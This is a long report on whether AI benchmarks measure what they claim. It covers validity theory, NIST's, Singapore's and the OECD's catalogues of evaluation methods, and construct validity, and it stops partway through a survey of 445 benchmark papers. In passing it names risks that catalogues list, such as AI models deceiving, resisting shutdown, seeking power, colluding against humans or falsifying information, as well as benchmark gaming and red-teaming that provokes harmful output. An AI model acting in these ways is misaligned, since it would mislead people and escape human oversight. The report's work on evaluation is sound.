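# Evaluating AI metrics and methodologies: cataloguing existing benchmarks and testing whether they measure what they claim

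## What a benchmark score is and what is inferred from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish its score alongside those of other models. The practice dates to the late 1980s and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded work on problems such as translation and object recognition, but the researchers had never come close to what they promised, and officials needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency replaced its ambitious goals with narrow problems that had public data, and scored every system on examples it had not seen before.

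Many more people now rely on benchmark scores. Developers use them to compare successive versions of a model and to advertise the best one. Regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release, and buyers want to know whether it can take over particular tasks in their organisation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that both groups use the term "capability evaluations" but want different things from them. Investors see the same published rankings and may read them as a sign of which company is ahead. The EU's AI Act, China's rules for generative AI services and the risk framework of NIST, the US federal measurement agency, have all raised the demand for measurable evidence of safety, though none of them prescribes a particular benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that whether a safety score reflects safety matters much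 more once officials or buyers act on it.

### One test, from prompt to percentage

Suppose that some lawyers write 200 multiple-choice questions about tenancy law, each with four options and one right answer, and publish the set as a test of legal reasoning. This example is invented, but the procedure is ordinary. Each question is an item. To take the test, a model needs a harness, meaning the software, instructions and tools through which it takes the benchmark. Here the harness is a short script. It puts the instruction "Reply with the letter of the correct option" before each question, sends the text to the model, searches the reply for a letter and compares that letter with the answer key. The model gets one point for a match and none otherwise. The metric is the rule that turns the outputs into one number, in this case the share of correct answers. The model gets 164 points out of 200,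 and its developer announces a score of 82%.

That 82% depends partly on the harness. If the model wrote out the right answer to six items but gave no letter, the script would have had nothing to compare and awarded no points for them. A script that accepted answers in words would have reported 85% for the same model on the same questions, and a harness that let the model search the statute book might have produced a different score.

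A metric can also measure partial matches instead of counting right answers. SQuAD, a benchmark of crowd-written questions about Wikipedia articles, scores a model by the word overlap between its answer and a reference answer. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that this gives only a one-dimensional view of the system's performance.

What most metrics share is an average. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it in terms of error:

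$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is the answer in the key, $n$ is the number of items, and $\ell$ is the penalty for each answer, which is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. On the tenancy test, the model missed 36 of 200 items, so its error is 18% and its published accuracy is 82%. The average doesn't show which items the model missed. Another model could also score 82% by missing 36 entirely different questions, such as all those about eviction.

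### Benchmarks among other methods

Metrics, benchmarks and evaluations are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A metric is a measure, such as the share of correct answers, that can be used for a spelling test or a test of tenancy law. A benchmark combines a metric with particular test items, such as 200 questions and their answer key. Evaluation is much broader, and Burden and colleagues define it as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. In a survey of more than 125 papers, they identify benchmarking as one of six broad approaches to evaluation. Benchmarking is appealing because, if every model faces the same items under the same conditions, a difference between two scores ought to come from the models.

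Red-teaming deliberately gives up that constancy. People or automated agents try to provoke harmful output from the model, and can adapt each attempt to its last reply. They are looking for the worst case, so one reliable way of getting the model to draft an illegal eviction notice counts as a finding, however well the model behaves on average. In a trial with human users, a city could give the model to half of its housing advisers and, after a month, compare the quality of their advice with that of the advisers without it. The outcome would depend on the advisers' habits and how far they trust the model, as well as on the model itself.

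### Constructs, and a bathroom scale

The lawyers called their benchmark a test of legal reasoning. Nobody can directly observe legal reasoning in a person or a model, only the answers they give. Social scientists call such an unobservable quality a construct, and they call defining it by something measurable operationalisation. EIN Presswire's *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements*, an article from March 2024, gives two examples from outside AI. A psychologist might operationalise spatial reasoning as how often people say they get lost while driving, and an education researcher might operationalise teacher quality as pupils' results in end-of-grade tests. Both measures are flawed, since drivers may underreport getting lost and test results depend on much besides the teacher. The 200 tenancy questions are likewise one of many possible operationalisations of legal reasoning.

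If a bathroom scale always reads five kilos too high, a person who weighs 70 kilos will see 75 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, since reliability is the degree to which a reading stays the same when the measurement is repeated. But it is not a valid measure of body weight, since validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the number as a measure of the construct. A scale whose readings varied by ten kilos would be neither reliable nor valid. Statisticians express this kind of variation as a standard error. A measurement therefore has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. The tenancy test might return 82% on every run and still measure only the ability to spot which of four options a lawyer wrote most carefully. According to the same article, AI researchers rarely check their measurements for either property.

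Someone on a diet can still trust the scale to show whether she has lost two kilos, because the five-kilo error cancels when she subtracts one reading from another. The same readings are therefore valid as measures of change in weight but not of weight itself. This is hard to reconcile with the older view of validity as a property of the test. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Kelley's 1927 definition, "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". By the 1980s testing specialists were tying validity to the conclusions that people draw from a score. Some theorists still treat it as a property of the instrument and ask, for instance, whether the construct causes the readings. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how to establish it.

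### From answers to a decision

Michael Kane, a researcher on educational testing, turned the newer view into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature gave plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of validity evidence but very little on which kind a given test needs. He proposed writing out the reasoning from the score to the conclusion as an argument with assumptions, then looking for evidence on the most doubtful ones.

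His example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. This use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra calculus requires, and that the pass mark is in the right place, all of which a careful test designer would check anyway. But it also assumes that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra, that students who pass the test would gain little from the course, and that the college could not do better by making the calculus course more flexible. These further assumptions have little to do with the test itself, but if they are false, the college may be wrong to use it. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) states the general idea that validating an interpretation or use of scores means judging how plausible the claims people base on them are.

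The approach applies fairly easily to AI. Suppose a city housing office reads about the 82% and puts the model on its public advice line. Five inferences lead from the model's answers to that decision.

1. Answers to score: the model really did get 82% of the items right.
2. Score to expected performance on similar items: it would get about 82% on fresh questions of the same kind.
3. Performance to construct: it does so because it can reason about law.
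4. Construct to behaviour in use: a model that can reason about law will give tenants sound advice.
5. Behaviour to decision: the office should therefore put it on the advice line.

Any of the five can fail. Scoring fails if the script misreads replies, or if Parliament amended the law after the lawyers wrote their answer key. It can also fail because the metric rewards the wrong thing, as Freiesleben and Zezulka show with ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s. Each ImageNet picture has one official label, although by one estimate about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible ones. To compensate, the contest let a model make five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the official label. For a picture labelled as a miniature schnauzer, a model therefore gets full marks for "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel,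 fan" but none for two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

Machine-learning researchers understand the step to similar items best, because it is a problem of statistical estimation. They want to estimate the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the model's average error over an endless supply of items from the same source. The observed error is a good estimate if the items had no influence on the model, each is an independent draw from that source, and there are enough of them. The tenancy test fails the first condition if its 200 questions were on the open web when the developer gathered its training data. Even without such leakage, "the same source" is hard to define. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by copying the original procedure, well-known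 models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The gap was smaller for more recent and more accurate models, which would be surprising if researchers had been tuning their models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attributed the gap to subtle differences in how the two sets were assembled.

More data of the same sort does not help show which construct a benchmark measures. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but every one also fits the made-up predicate "grue", which covers emeralds examined before some future date if they are green, and emeralds first examined after it if they are blue. The evidence supports both descriptions equally well, though they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a model's success on legal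 questions fits "general legal reasoning", but it also fits "answering legal questions when the text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". Another thousand items by the same lawyers might not separate these explanations. A task with different demands could, such as one where the model has to find the current law itself and write a memo with citations.

Tenants' questions don't come with four answer options and may leave out the date on the lease, and the product that answers them may be the tested model plus a search tool and a page of the city's own instructions. Reynolds cites a related case from legal research. Vendors had advertised tools as free of hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools looked up real documents before answering, but Magesh and colleagues, in a preregistered evaluation, measured hallucination on more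 than 17% of queries. The vendors argued from the design of their tools, whereas the housing office's case involves a benchmark score, but both inferences go from a property of the system to its conduct with real requests.

Even if the advice turns out to be sound nine times in ten, whether the office should use the model still depends on what happens to the tenants who get bad advice, and on what the human advisers would have told them. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask that the rule for making such a decision reflect the real benefits and drawbacks, treat subgroups fairly and do no wider damage. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks these questions should not be treated as part of validity, because support for what a score means and support for using it are incompatible concerns. The disagreement is partly about the word "validity". On either view, a good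 case that the test measures legal reasoning does not settle whether a city should rely on the model.

### When good links make no chain

Reynolds argues that checking the five links one at a time and adding up the results can fail even when every check succeeds. Kane's maxim that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link" applies only if the links connect. Suppose the lawyers properly show that their score predicts performance on new questions of the same type, and the housing office properly shows that its advisers make fewer mistakes when they check drafts from a chatbot built on the model. Both studies are about "legal work", but the lawyers tested a bare model on multiple-choice items, while the office tested a product with a human reviewer on real cases, so the conclusion of one is not a premise of the other. The office has good grounds to go ahead, all of which come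 from its own trial rather than from the 82% score.

The other remedy is to claim less. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe validation as a loop: researchers state the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, reduce the inference to what the evidence supports, and repeat. On ImageNet, absolute scores drop sharply when the images change even slightly, so an error rate of 4% there does not mean 4% elsewhere. The ranking of the models mostly holds, and one study that tried 16 models on other image-classification tasks found it almost perfectly preserved. ImageNet is therefore poor for absolute values but quite good for comparisons, which were what researchers needed to track progress in the field. The housing office, however, needs to know how often the advice is wrong, which it cannot learn from a ranking.

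Conclusions drawn from low scores also need an argument. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data from more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out by the age of 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Some readers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this conclusion holds only if the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the survey recorded the features that matter. Similarly, before a safety official concludes from a failed test that a model lacks a dangerous skill, she has to rule out that the harness, the instructions or the choice of items kept the skill from showing.

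## The catalogue: why a public body would first list existing methods

A housing office that wants to know how often a chatbot gives tenants bad advice may be able to use a test that a company or university has already built, but it first has to find one. A catalogue of existing evaluation methods, kept by a government agency, would shorten the search. Officials need measures because laws, contracts and official guidance call for evidence about AI systems. Many measures exist, but they are scattered, and people use their names inconsistently. The case for cataloguing them before doing anything more ambitious is that a list costs much less than a new test, and that without a list an agency cannot see which measures duplicate one another, which risks have none, and which popular measures it should check first.

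The AI developer Anthropic made an early proposal for a catalogue in its memo *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (April 2023). The memo asked for an extra $15 million for NIST's work on AI and listed projects the money could fund, including cataloguing the evaluations and benchmarks of industry and academia and studying whether they were scientifically valid. It gave little argument for the catalogue.

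### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the law does not define how to measure either. Under Article 15(2), the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes, which are responsible for measurement standards. That provision does not mention a catalogue of existing methods, but an official who funded new tests without one would risk paying for a test that a university had already published.

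Buyers have a similar problem. If the housing office writes "the system must be accurate" into a tender, every bidder can report whichever test its product does best on. The office can prevent this by naming a test, but only if it knows which tests exist. NIST's risk framework describes trustworthy AI as safe, secure, fair and so on, but an organisation that follows this official guidance still has to find a way to measure each quality.

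### Thousands of tests and some confusing names

Nobody has an exact count of AI tests, but in a chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo estimate that there are thousands of benchmarks, competitions and datasets. They wanted to use an existing scheme to describe these tests, but found none that worked consistently across the field, so they devised their own.

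Different metrics can also share a name. NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online catalogue of AI metrics and measurement methods, has two entries called "attack success rate". One is the percentage of deliberately manipulated inputs that a model misclassifies. The other is the fraction of cases in which an adversary uses a model or dataset to correctly link a person to an identity or a sensitive attribute. If a supplier reports only an attack success rate of 5%, the buyer cannot tell which one the supplier measured.

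The opposite also happens. "Feature recall" and "mean recall" have separate entries that nobody has yet merged, but both measure how many of the features a model really uses appear in an explanation of its behaviour, and both cite the same 2016 paper. An auditor who wanted two independent checks on an explanation might pick these two. With the definitions in one list, the auditor can quickly see that they are nearly the same, which is a small point in favour of cataloguing.

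### Inside NIST's Metrology Center

In November 2026 the Center held nearly 150 entries, about 20 of them language-model benchmarks. The rest are a mixture of fairness formulas, statistics for agreement between annotators, red-teaming techniques, software packages, user surveys and field pilots. Each entry follows the same form. This is how NIST describes ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles:

| Field | Entry |
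|---|---|
| Type | Measurement method |
| Name | ARC AGI |
| Applied definition | A reasoning benchmark series with public tasks and private held-out data for official evaluations |
| Characteristics from NIST's risk framework | Valid & Reliable; Accurate & Bias-Managed |
| Lifecycle stages | Build; Use; Operate & Monitor |
| Primary application in testing | Language model benchmark evaluation |
| References | One 2025 paper, on ARC-AGI-2 |

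Some entries also list software tools. The catalogue format makes methods easy to find. For example, a bank that wants to check a lending model for discrimination can look under fairness, see that there are several definitions to choose from, and compare the formal definitions of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. Demographic parity requires that each group get a positive outcome equally often, while equal opportunity requires this only among the people who deserve one.

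The form has no field for evidence that a method measures what its name suggests, or for whether the best models still score differently on it. NIST's entry for ImageNet, for example, does not mention that ImageNet scores are better for ranking models than for predicting their error rates.

Filing errors matter in a catalogue that people search by category. Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more. NIST files Fleiss' kappa under annotator agreement but Cohen's under fairness, so someone who filters the list for annotator agreement will miss Cohen's, the better known of the two.

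Anyone with a free account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, can propose an entry by submitting a short file about a single metric or method, which takes about half an hour with an online guide. The review and the file are both public, so NIST warns people not to submit confidential material. Public review makes the process easy to inspect, but tests that companies use privately stay out of the catalogue unless the companies decide to publish them. This could be a large omission from a list that should cover what industry already does, though nobody outside the companies can tell how many tests are missing.

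NIST also states that including a resource is not an endorsement, a validation or a finding that it suits any purpose. The Center is therefore an index that can help the housing office find candidate methods, but the office, or somebody it trusts, still has to check them.

### Singapore's draft catalogue

Singapore's government had tried something more ambitious in October 2023 with *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, a discussion draft from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore set up to develop open-source AI testing tools. LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. The draft is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what officials can do with a list of existing methods.

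Its compilers imagined an organisation that was thinking of building or deploying a language model. Such an organisation would want to know what the model can do in general, how well it performs in a field such as medicine, what might go wrong and how people could misuse it. They combined these questions with a survey of the research and arrived at five categories:

- general capabilities, such as reasoning, summarising and using tools
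- domain-specific capabilities, in law, medicine and finance
- safety and trustworthiness, including bias, toxicity and robustness
- extreme risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or resisting shutdown
- undesirable uses, such as disinformation.

An annex then listed tests under each heading and described the approach behind each test. Most of the tests were benchmarks, and some were red-teaming exercises by people or by other models. The annex also distinguished between scoring by formula, by human judges and by another model.

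The blank and nearly blank rows are the most informative part. The annex listed one benchmark under law, LegalBench, and one paper under finance. The housing office would have found a single place to start. Tests of bias and toxicity were mostly in English and reflected Western ideas of what is offensive. The compilers found no tests for ten extreme risks. Five were dangerous capabilities, including deception, long-term planning and building new AI systems. The other five concerned alignment, meaning whether a model uses its abilities as people intend, and included power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems against human interests.

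A catalogue can reveal gaps, provided somebody checks what is behind each entry. A blank row can mean that no test exists or that the compilers failed to find one, and the AI Verify Foundation acknowledged that it might have missed existing work. A full row can also mislead. The annex lists BLiMP, a test of English grammar, under summarisation. The same three tasks appear under both persuasion and disinformation, so anyone who counted entries would overestimate the number of separate tests. For offensive cyber skills and weapons, the only source is OpenAI's report on its own model, GPT-4, which shows that somebody had looked into the risk but isn't a test that another laboratory could run.

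The compilers also used the list to recommend a minimum set of safety tests for every language model before release. They began with the 11 principles of an existing Singaporean testing framework and selected seven relevant to developing and testing models. They then dropped four of these. They dropped explainability because nobody could say reliably why a language model had produced a given answer, and reproducibility because a model for creative writing shouldn't give the same answer every time. They dropped human oversight and security because both depended mainly on the organisation around the model. This left robustness, fairness and data governance, which they turned into five things to test: robustness, factuality, bias, toxicity and data governance.

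They then named tests for each. For factuality they chose TruthfulQA, among others, and noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it. For toxicity they chose RealToxicityPrompts, with an automated scoring service to rate the replies. Data governance, meaning whether a model repeats its training data, was harder to test because developers rarely disclose that data. They recommended checking whether the model would reproduce personal details from a well-known collection of emails from the energy company Enron, which they assumed was probably in the training data. A model trained without the Enron emails could pass this test and still repeat other personal data, such as medical records.

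The AI Verify Foundation said that recommending the tests did not mean endorsing their reliability or validity. It had chosen them because they were comprehensive, easy to run and easy to scale. But it also called them a necessary step towards a minimum level of safety. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody has shown that a test measures bias, passing it does not establish a minimum level of fairness, although failing it badly might still be a useful warning.

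### The OECD's maps

The OECD runs an online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which accepts outside submissions and is similar in form to NIST's catalogue. Two chapters written for the OECD's project on AI and the future of skills also map evaluations, each with a different approach.

Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro mapped evaluation campaigns, which are organised efforts to test many systems on a common task. They drew on the records of NIST and of LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, each of which had run hundreds of evaluations. For every task, the map gives the kind of input data, the campaign, its dates and the systems' rough success rate. It also records whether a single model or a chain of separate components does the whole task, and whether the task is one people do at work, such as translating a newspaper, or a technical step towards one, such as spotting names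 in a text.

The entry for machine translation shows how much can depend on one of these fields. It gives a success rate of about 35%, because the automatic metric accepts only one correct translation of each sentence. When people judged the output, the rate was above 70%. A user who compared tasks by the success column alone would think machine translation performed much worse than it did.

The map also helps explain why some areas have no tests. According to Messina and colleagues, companies usually pay for evaluations only once a technology is fairly mature and could make money. They found that finance, health care, transport and several other fields lacked official benchmarks. Their selection rule may have widened the gaps, since they included only tasks for which at least one evaluation campaign had led to significant progress. This rule could easily exclude a campaign that failed because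 the task was too hard or too vague, even though such a failure might teach an agency a good deal about what to try next.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo wanted a catalogue that would also describe the quality of each test. They adapted ideas from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing and arrived at 18 questions, or "facets", grouped under validity, consistency and fairness. The questions include whether the items are a representative or a biased sample of what the test should cover, and whether the score depends only on the intended skill. Others are whether repeating the test would give the same result and whether the test favours a particular technology or culture.

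Four students of AI-related subjects then rated 36 tests. They judged that about 27% had biased coverage and about a third were affected by skills other than the one being tested. Nearly all the tests used fixed datasets. The researchers had deliberately chosen popular, current and varied tests, so these percentages cannot be generalised to the thousands of others.

The raters disagreed most about the questions a buyer would most want answered. They mostly agreed on whether scoring was automatic and on whether the system worked alone or with people. But on five facets, including representativeness, interference from other skills and whether the test measured a general capability or only one task, they disagreed on between a third and a half of the tests. The published description of a test often didn't give enough information to rate it, so raters looked for related papers and sometimes found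 different ones. An agency could add a "validity" column to its catalogue, but if one person filled it in after an hour's reading, a colleague might well fill it in differently.

Messina and colleagues applied the same facets to eight of the official campaigns. The campaigns came closer to real-life conditions than the 36 benchmarks, but the benchmarks more often had automatic scoring and exactly repeatable results. The two groups are small, and the difference may come from what the campaigns' sponsors needed. Still, an agency that catalogued only downloadable benchmarks would probably leave out some of the most realistic tests it had.

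### What a list costs

Adding a bare entry to a catalogue takes less work than creating a new test. NIST estimates half an hour per submission, plus the reviewers' time. BIG-bench, a benchmark with 204 language tasks, had 444 authors from more than 100 institutions. It is an extreme case, but even an ordinary new test needs people to write items, check the answers and run the models.

Listing existing tests costs less than building new ones, but the saving shrinks once the catalogue includes judgements. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had four people rate each of the first 13 tests, then cut this to two per test so that they could cover more with the same resources. Six people, including the two of them, covered 36 tests. An agency that wanted similar ratings for 1,000 tests would need a permanent staff and would have to revise the ratings when tests changed. Leaving out the ratings would save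 money but give buyers less information about the tests.

In the United States, the AI Development Practices Act (H.R. 9466), a 2024 bill in Congress, would have directed NIST to "catalog and evaluate" emerging practices and norms for communicating certain characteristics of AI systems, including transparency, robustness, resilience, security, safety and usability, according to the science-policy news service FYI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

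The word "evaluate" distinguishes the bill from the Metrology Center, because NIST would have had to assess the practices it listed. But those practices concerned communication. The bill would have directly covered a standard fact sheet that tells buyers how robust a model is, and would have covered a benchmark that measures robustness less directly, as a source of the numbers on the sheet. An agency could have had an excellent fact sheet without knowing whether the numbers on it were any good.

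### Objections to starting with a list

Catalogues go out of date. In November 2026, NIST's entry for ARC-AGI still cited only the paper on the second version of the puzzles, eight months after the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, had released a third. The AI Verify Foundation wrote in 2023 that its own catalogue would need constant updating to remain relevant. Open submissions spread the work, but they depend on people volunteering corrections, and the people who know a benchmark best are often its creators, who have little reason to report that it is obsolete.

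An old list is still useful if it shows its date. In 2023, Singapore found no tests for ten extreme risks, including dual-use science and deception. NIST's later catalogue includes WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and a "falsification rate" from a 2025 paper, which measures how often a model falsifies information to achieve a goal. Neither test covers all of the risk it addresses. But readers who compare the two lists can see where researchers have begun to fill the gaps, which would be hard to work out from the papers alone.

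People may also treat a listing as approval. NIST disclaims any endorsement, but its labels may suggest otherwise. The ARC-AGI, MMLU and TruthfulQA entries all carry the tag "Valid & Reliable". The tag means that the method can help assess whether an AI system is valid and reliable, one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's risk framework. A procurement officer who has never read the framework could easily mistake it for a finding by NIST that the benchmark itself is valid. The Center also lists CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping in which researchers have found serious faults, in the same neutral form as everything else.

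A disclaimer at the top of a page doesn't address this well, because a person who arrives through a search or copies a single entry into a report may never see it. It would be safer to give every entry a status, such as "not examined", "examined for this use" or "known faults", with a link to the evidence. NIST has separate work on testing guidance and on blind tests with data that developers never see, so an entry could in principle link to an official assessment where one exists. Most entries would probably be marked "not examined" for years, which would make the list look less impressive than it does now but harder to misread.

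A more basic objection is that any list of existing tests is biased toward what was easy to measure. The mapping of official campaigns supports this, since companies mostly fund tests of mature and profitable technology, and so does Singapore's choice of tests that were easy to run and scale. An agency that picks its priorities from such a list may spend years improving tests of school mathematics while nobody tests whether a benefits chatbot misleads people with poor English.

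Whether a catalogue reveals gaps depends on where its categories come from. Singapore's has ten blank rows because its compilers took their list of extreme risks from an earlier paper and then looked for tests to match. If they had grouped the tests they found instead, there would have been no blank rows. NIST's catalogue is an alphabetical list of existing methods, so it has no row for a risk without a test. An agency that wants to find gaps should therefore list the harms and abilities it cares about before it looks at any benchmarks. It will still overlook harms that nobody has thought of, but it will not assume that the existing tests cover everything it needs to measure.

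Some would go further and say that an agency should start from a decision and ignore the catalogue until it knows what evidence the decision needs. Kane's method of writing out the argument from a score to its use lends this view some support. The housing office wants to know how often tenants will get bad advice from the whole service, including the human advisers. NIST's catalogue has no legal benchmark, but it has an entry for field pilots that refers to Pennsylvania's trial of ChatGPT. An official who browsed the benchmarks before considering the office's question might settle for MMLU, a broad exam, because it was listed, instead of going straight to the pilot.

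I think this objection would be right for a single office if the sequence were rigid, but the office still has to find out how others have run pilots.

The argument for starting from a particular decision is weaker for a national agency, because it serves thousands of offices with different decisions and cannot start from each one. The AI Verify Foundation sensibly left each organisation to decide which capabilities mattered for its own use, and proposed common tests only for safety concerns that apply to almost any use. It also advised organisations to prefer tests suited to their own users and to use generic ones only when they had nothing better. A catalogue could support this approach by recording which decisions people have used each method for and how well it worked.

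### A survey of faults to go with the list

Singapore's catalogue already contained a short account of what can go wrong with each scoring method. Human judges tend to give middling marks and get tired. Using a language model as the judge is 22 times cheaper and 129 times faster by one estimate, but the model can favour answers because of their position in the prompt, their length or the fact that it wrote them. Someone who reads this before choosing a test knows to shuffle the order of the answers. However, the account covers types of method, and an agency would need something similar for benchmarks in general.

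*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a broader survey by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years that discuss shortcomings in benchmarking. Some faults are in the tests themselves: biased datasets, poor documentation, items that leak into training data, and differences in score that are only noise. Others come from how people use benchmarks. Developers compete for the top score and may game the test to get it, and a test may not measure the ability in its title. The reviewers also criticise testing text models once and in isolation, when many systems now handle images and sound and work alongside people and other software.

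The review gathers studies that discuss shortcomings, so it cannot show how common each fault is. A hundred critical papers might describe a hundred bad benchmarks or the same ten. A catalogue could help show how common the faults are if an agency checked each entry for them, starting with the benchmarks that regulators and buyers rely on most.

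## Construct validity: what it takes to say that a test measures what it names

An agency checking its catalogue will quickly find a dead link or an outdated reference, but it will have much more trouble telling whether a benchmark with "reasoning" or "bias" in its title measures reasoning or bias. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since the 1950s, because anxiety and intelligence can't be observed directly either, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

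### From anxiety to legal reasoning

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. A tester could compare the scores with an outside result, such as later performance at work, or show that the items were a fair sample of a known body of material. Neither method helped much with personality tests, because no outside result establishes how anxious a person is, for example, and nobody has a complete list of anxious behaviors to sample from. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the committee, explained its proposal for such cases in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

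Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its links to other constructs and to things anyone can observe. They called these links a nomological network. An anxious student, for example, should sweat on hearing that she has failed an exam, and her friends should find her tense. If high scorers on an anxiety test repeatedly show neither sign, the tester has to give up the claim that it measures anxiety. The tester also has to rule out other explanations. If the high scorers sweat because they are academically ambitious, their scores should also vary with their social class and career plans. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation" in reply to some testers of the time who had offered only elaborate reasons why their tests ought to work.

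Their example of a success is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat. But its readings roughly agreed with touch, different observers read it the same way, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. By the time physicists explained why mercury expands with heat, they trusted the thermometer more than touch. So a measure can start from a vague idea and end up better than the poor standard it was first checked against.

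Samuel Messick later treated all validity as construct validity. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates his 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. Comparisons with outside results and checks on the choice of items are both part of construct validity, because both help explain what a score means. Messick also included the social consequences of testing, which Cizek would keep separate.

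Messick names two main threats to construct validity. A test may leave out an important part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or something other than the construct may affect the scores (construct-irrelevant variance). The invented tenancy test from the first section has both problems. It doesn't require a model to find the relevant law, although lawyers spend much of their time doing so. Its scores also depend on whether the model answers with a letter, which makes the test harder for reasons unrelated to law. An irrelevant cue could also make it easier, for example if the right option were usually the longest.

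Whether something that affects test scores is irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal in American teaching standards. If a benchmark doesn't define its construct, users can't tell whether such a skill distorts the scores or is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

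In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that this whole tradition had made validity too complicated. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, they treated validity as a matter of truth, meaning that the scores either measure the attribute or they don't. Evidence helps people find out which, but a test can be invalid even when the evidence for it is persuasive.

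This is a demanding condition for a language model. "Legal reasoning" might be one capacity that affects all 200 of the model's answers, or it might be a name for several separate skills, such as recalling statutes and spotting exceptions, that tend to go together in lawyers but not in software. In that case the test would measure no single attribute, though narrower tests of each skill could still be valid. Cronbach and Meehl are more lenient and let a construct begin as a summary of behaviours that seem to go together, provided it predicts behaviour nobody has yet examined.

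An agency can use either definition, but Borsboom's condition is easier to test by experiment on models than on people. A researcher could train one copy of a model on legal cases and another on multiple-choice quizzes about unrelated subjects, then give both the tenancy test. If the quizzes raised the score as much as the cases did, the test would be measuring something other than law.

### Face, content and criterion evidence

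Face evidence is the judgement that a test looks like a measure of its construct. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, looks like a test of mathematics. That is a reason to take it seriously, but a pupil or a model can also fail a word problem by misreading it. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test, because frequent misreadings change what a low score means. An instrument can also work without looking like a measure of its construct, as the thermometer did.

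To provide content evidence, the tester defines the full range of relevant tasks and shows that the test items are a fair sample of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Some AI benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the questions are a poor sample of calculation tasks, and a model's score on them reveals little about how it handles larger numbers.

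Criterion evidence comes from comparing test scores with a separate measure of what the tester cares about. For a benchmark of medical exam questions, the separate measure could be how much a model helps doctors in practice. The comparison is only as reliable as that measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and point out that straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test. If doctors rate a chatbot's advice by reading it, a confident tone may influence them as much as whether the advice is medically sound.

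### What 445 papers disclosed

Bean and colleagues studied how often the creators of AI benchmarks provide evidence of this kind. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They then used a small OpenAI model to discard articles that did not introduce a benchmark, or whose benchmark needed sound or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445.

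The automatic filter found eight of the nine relevant articles in a sample of 50 that people also sorted by hand. It probably missed some benchmarks, but nine articles are too few to estimate how many.

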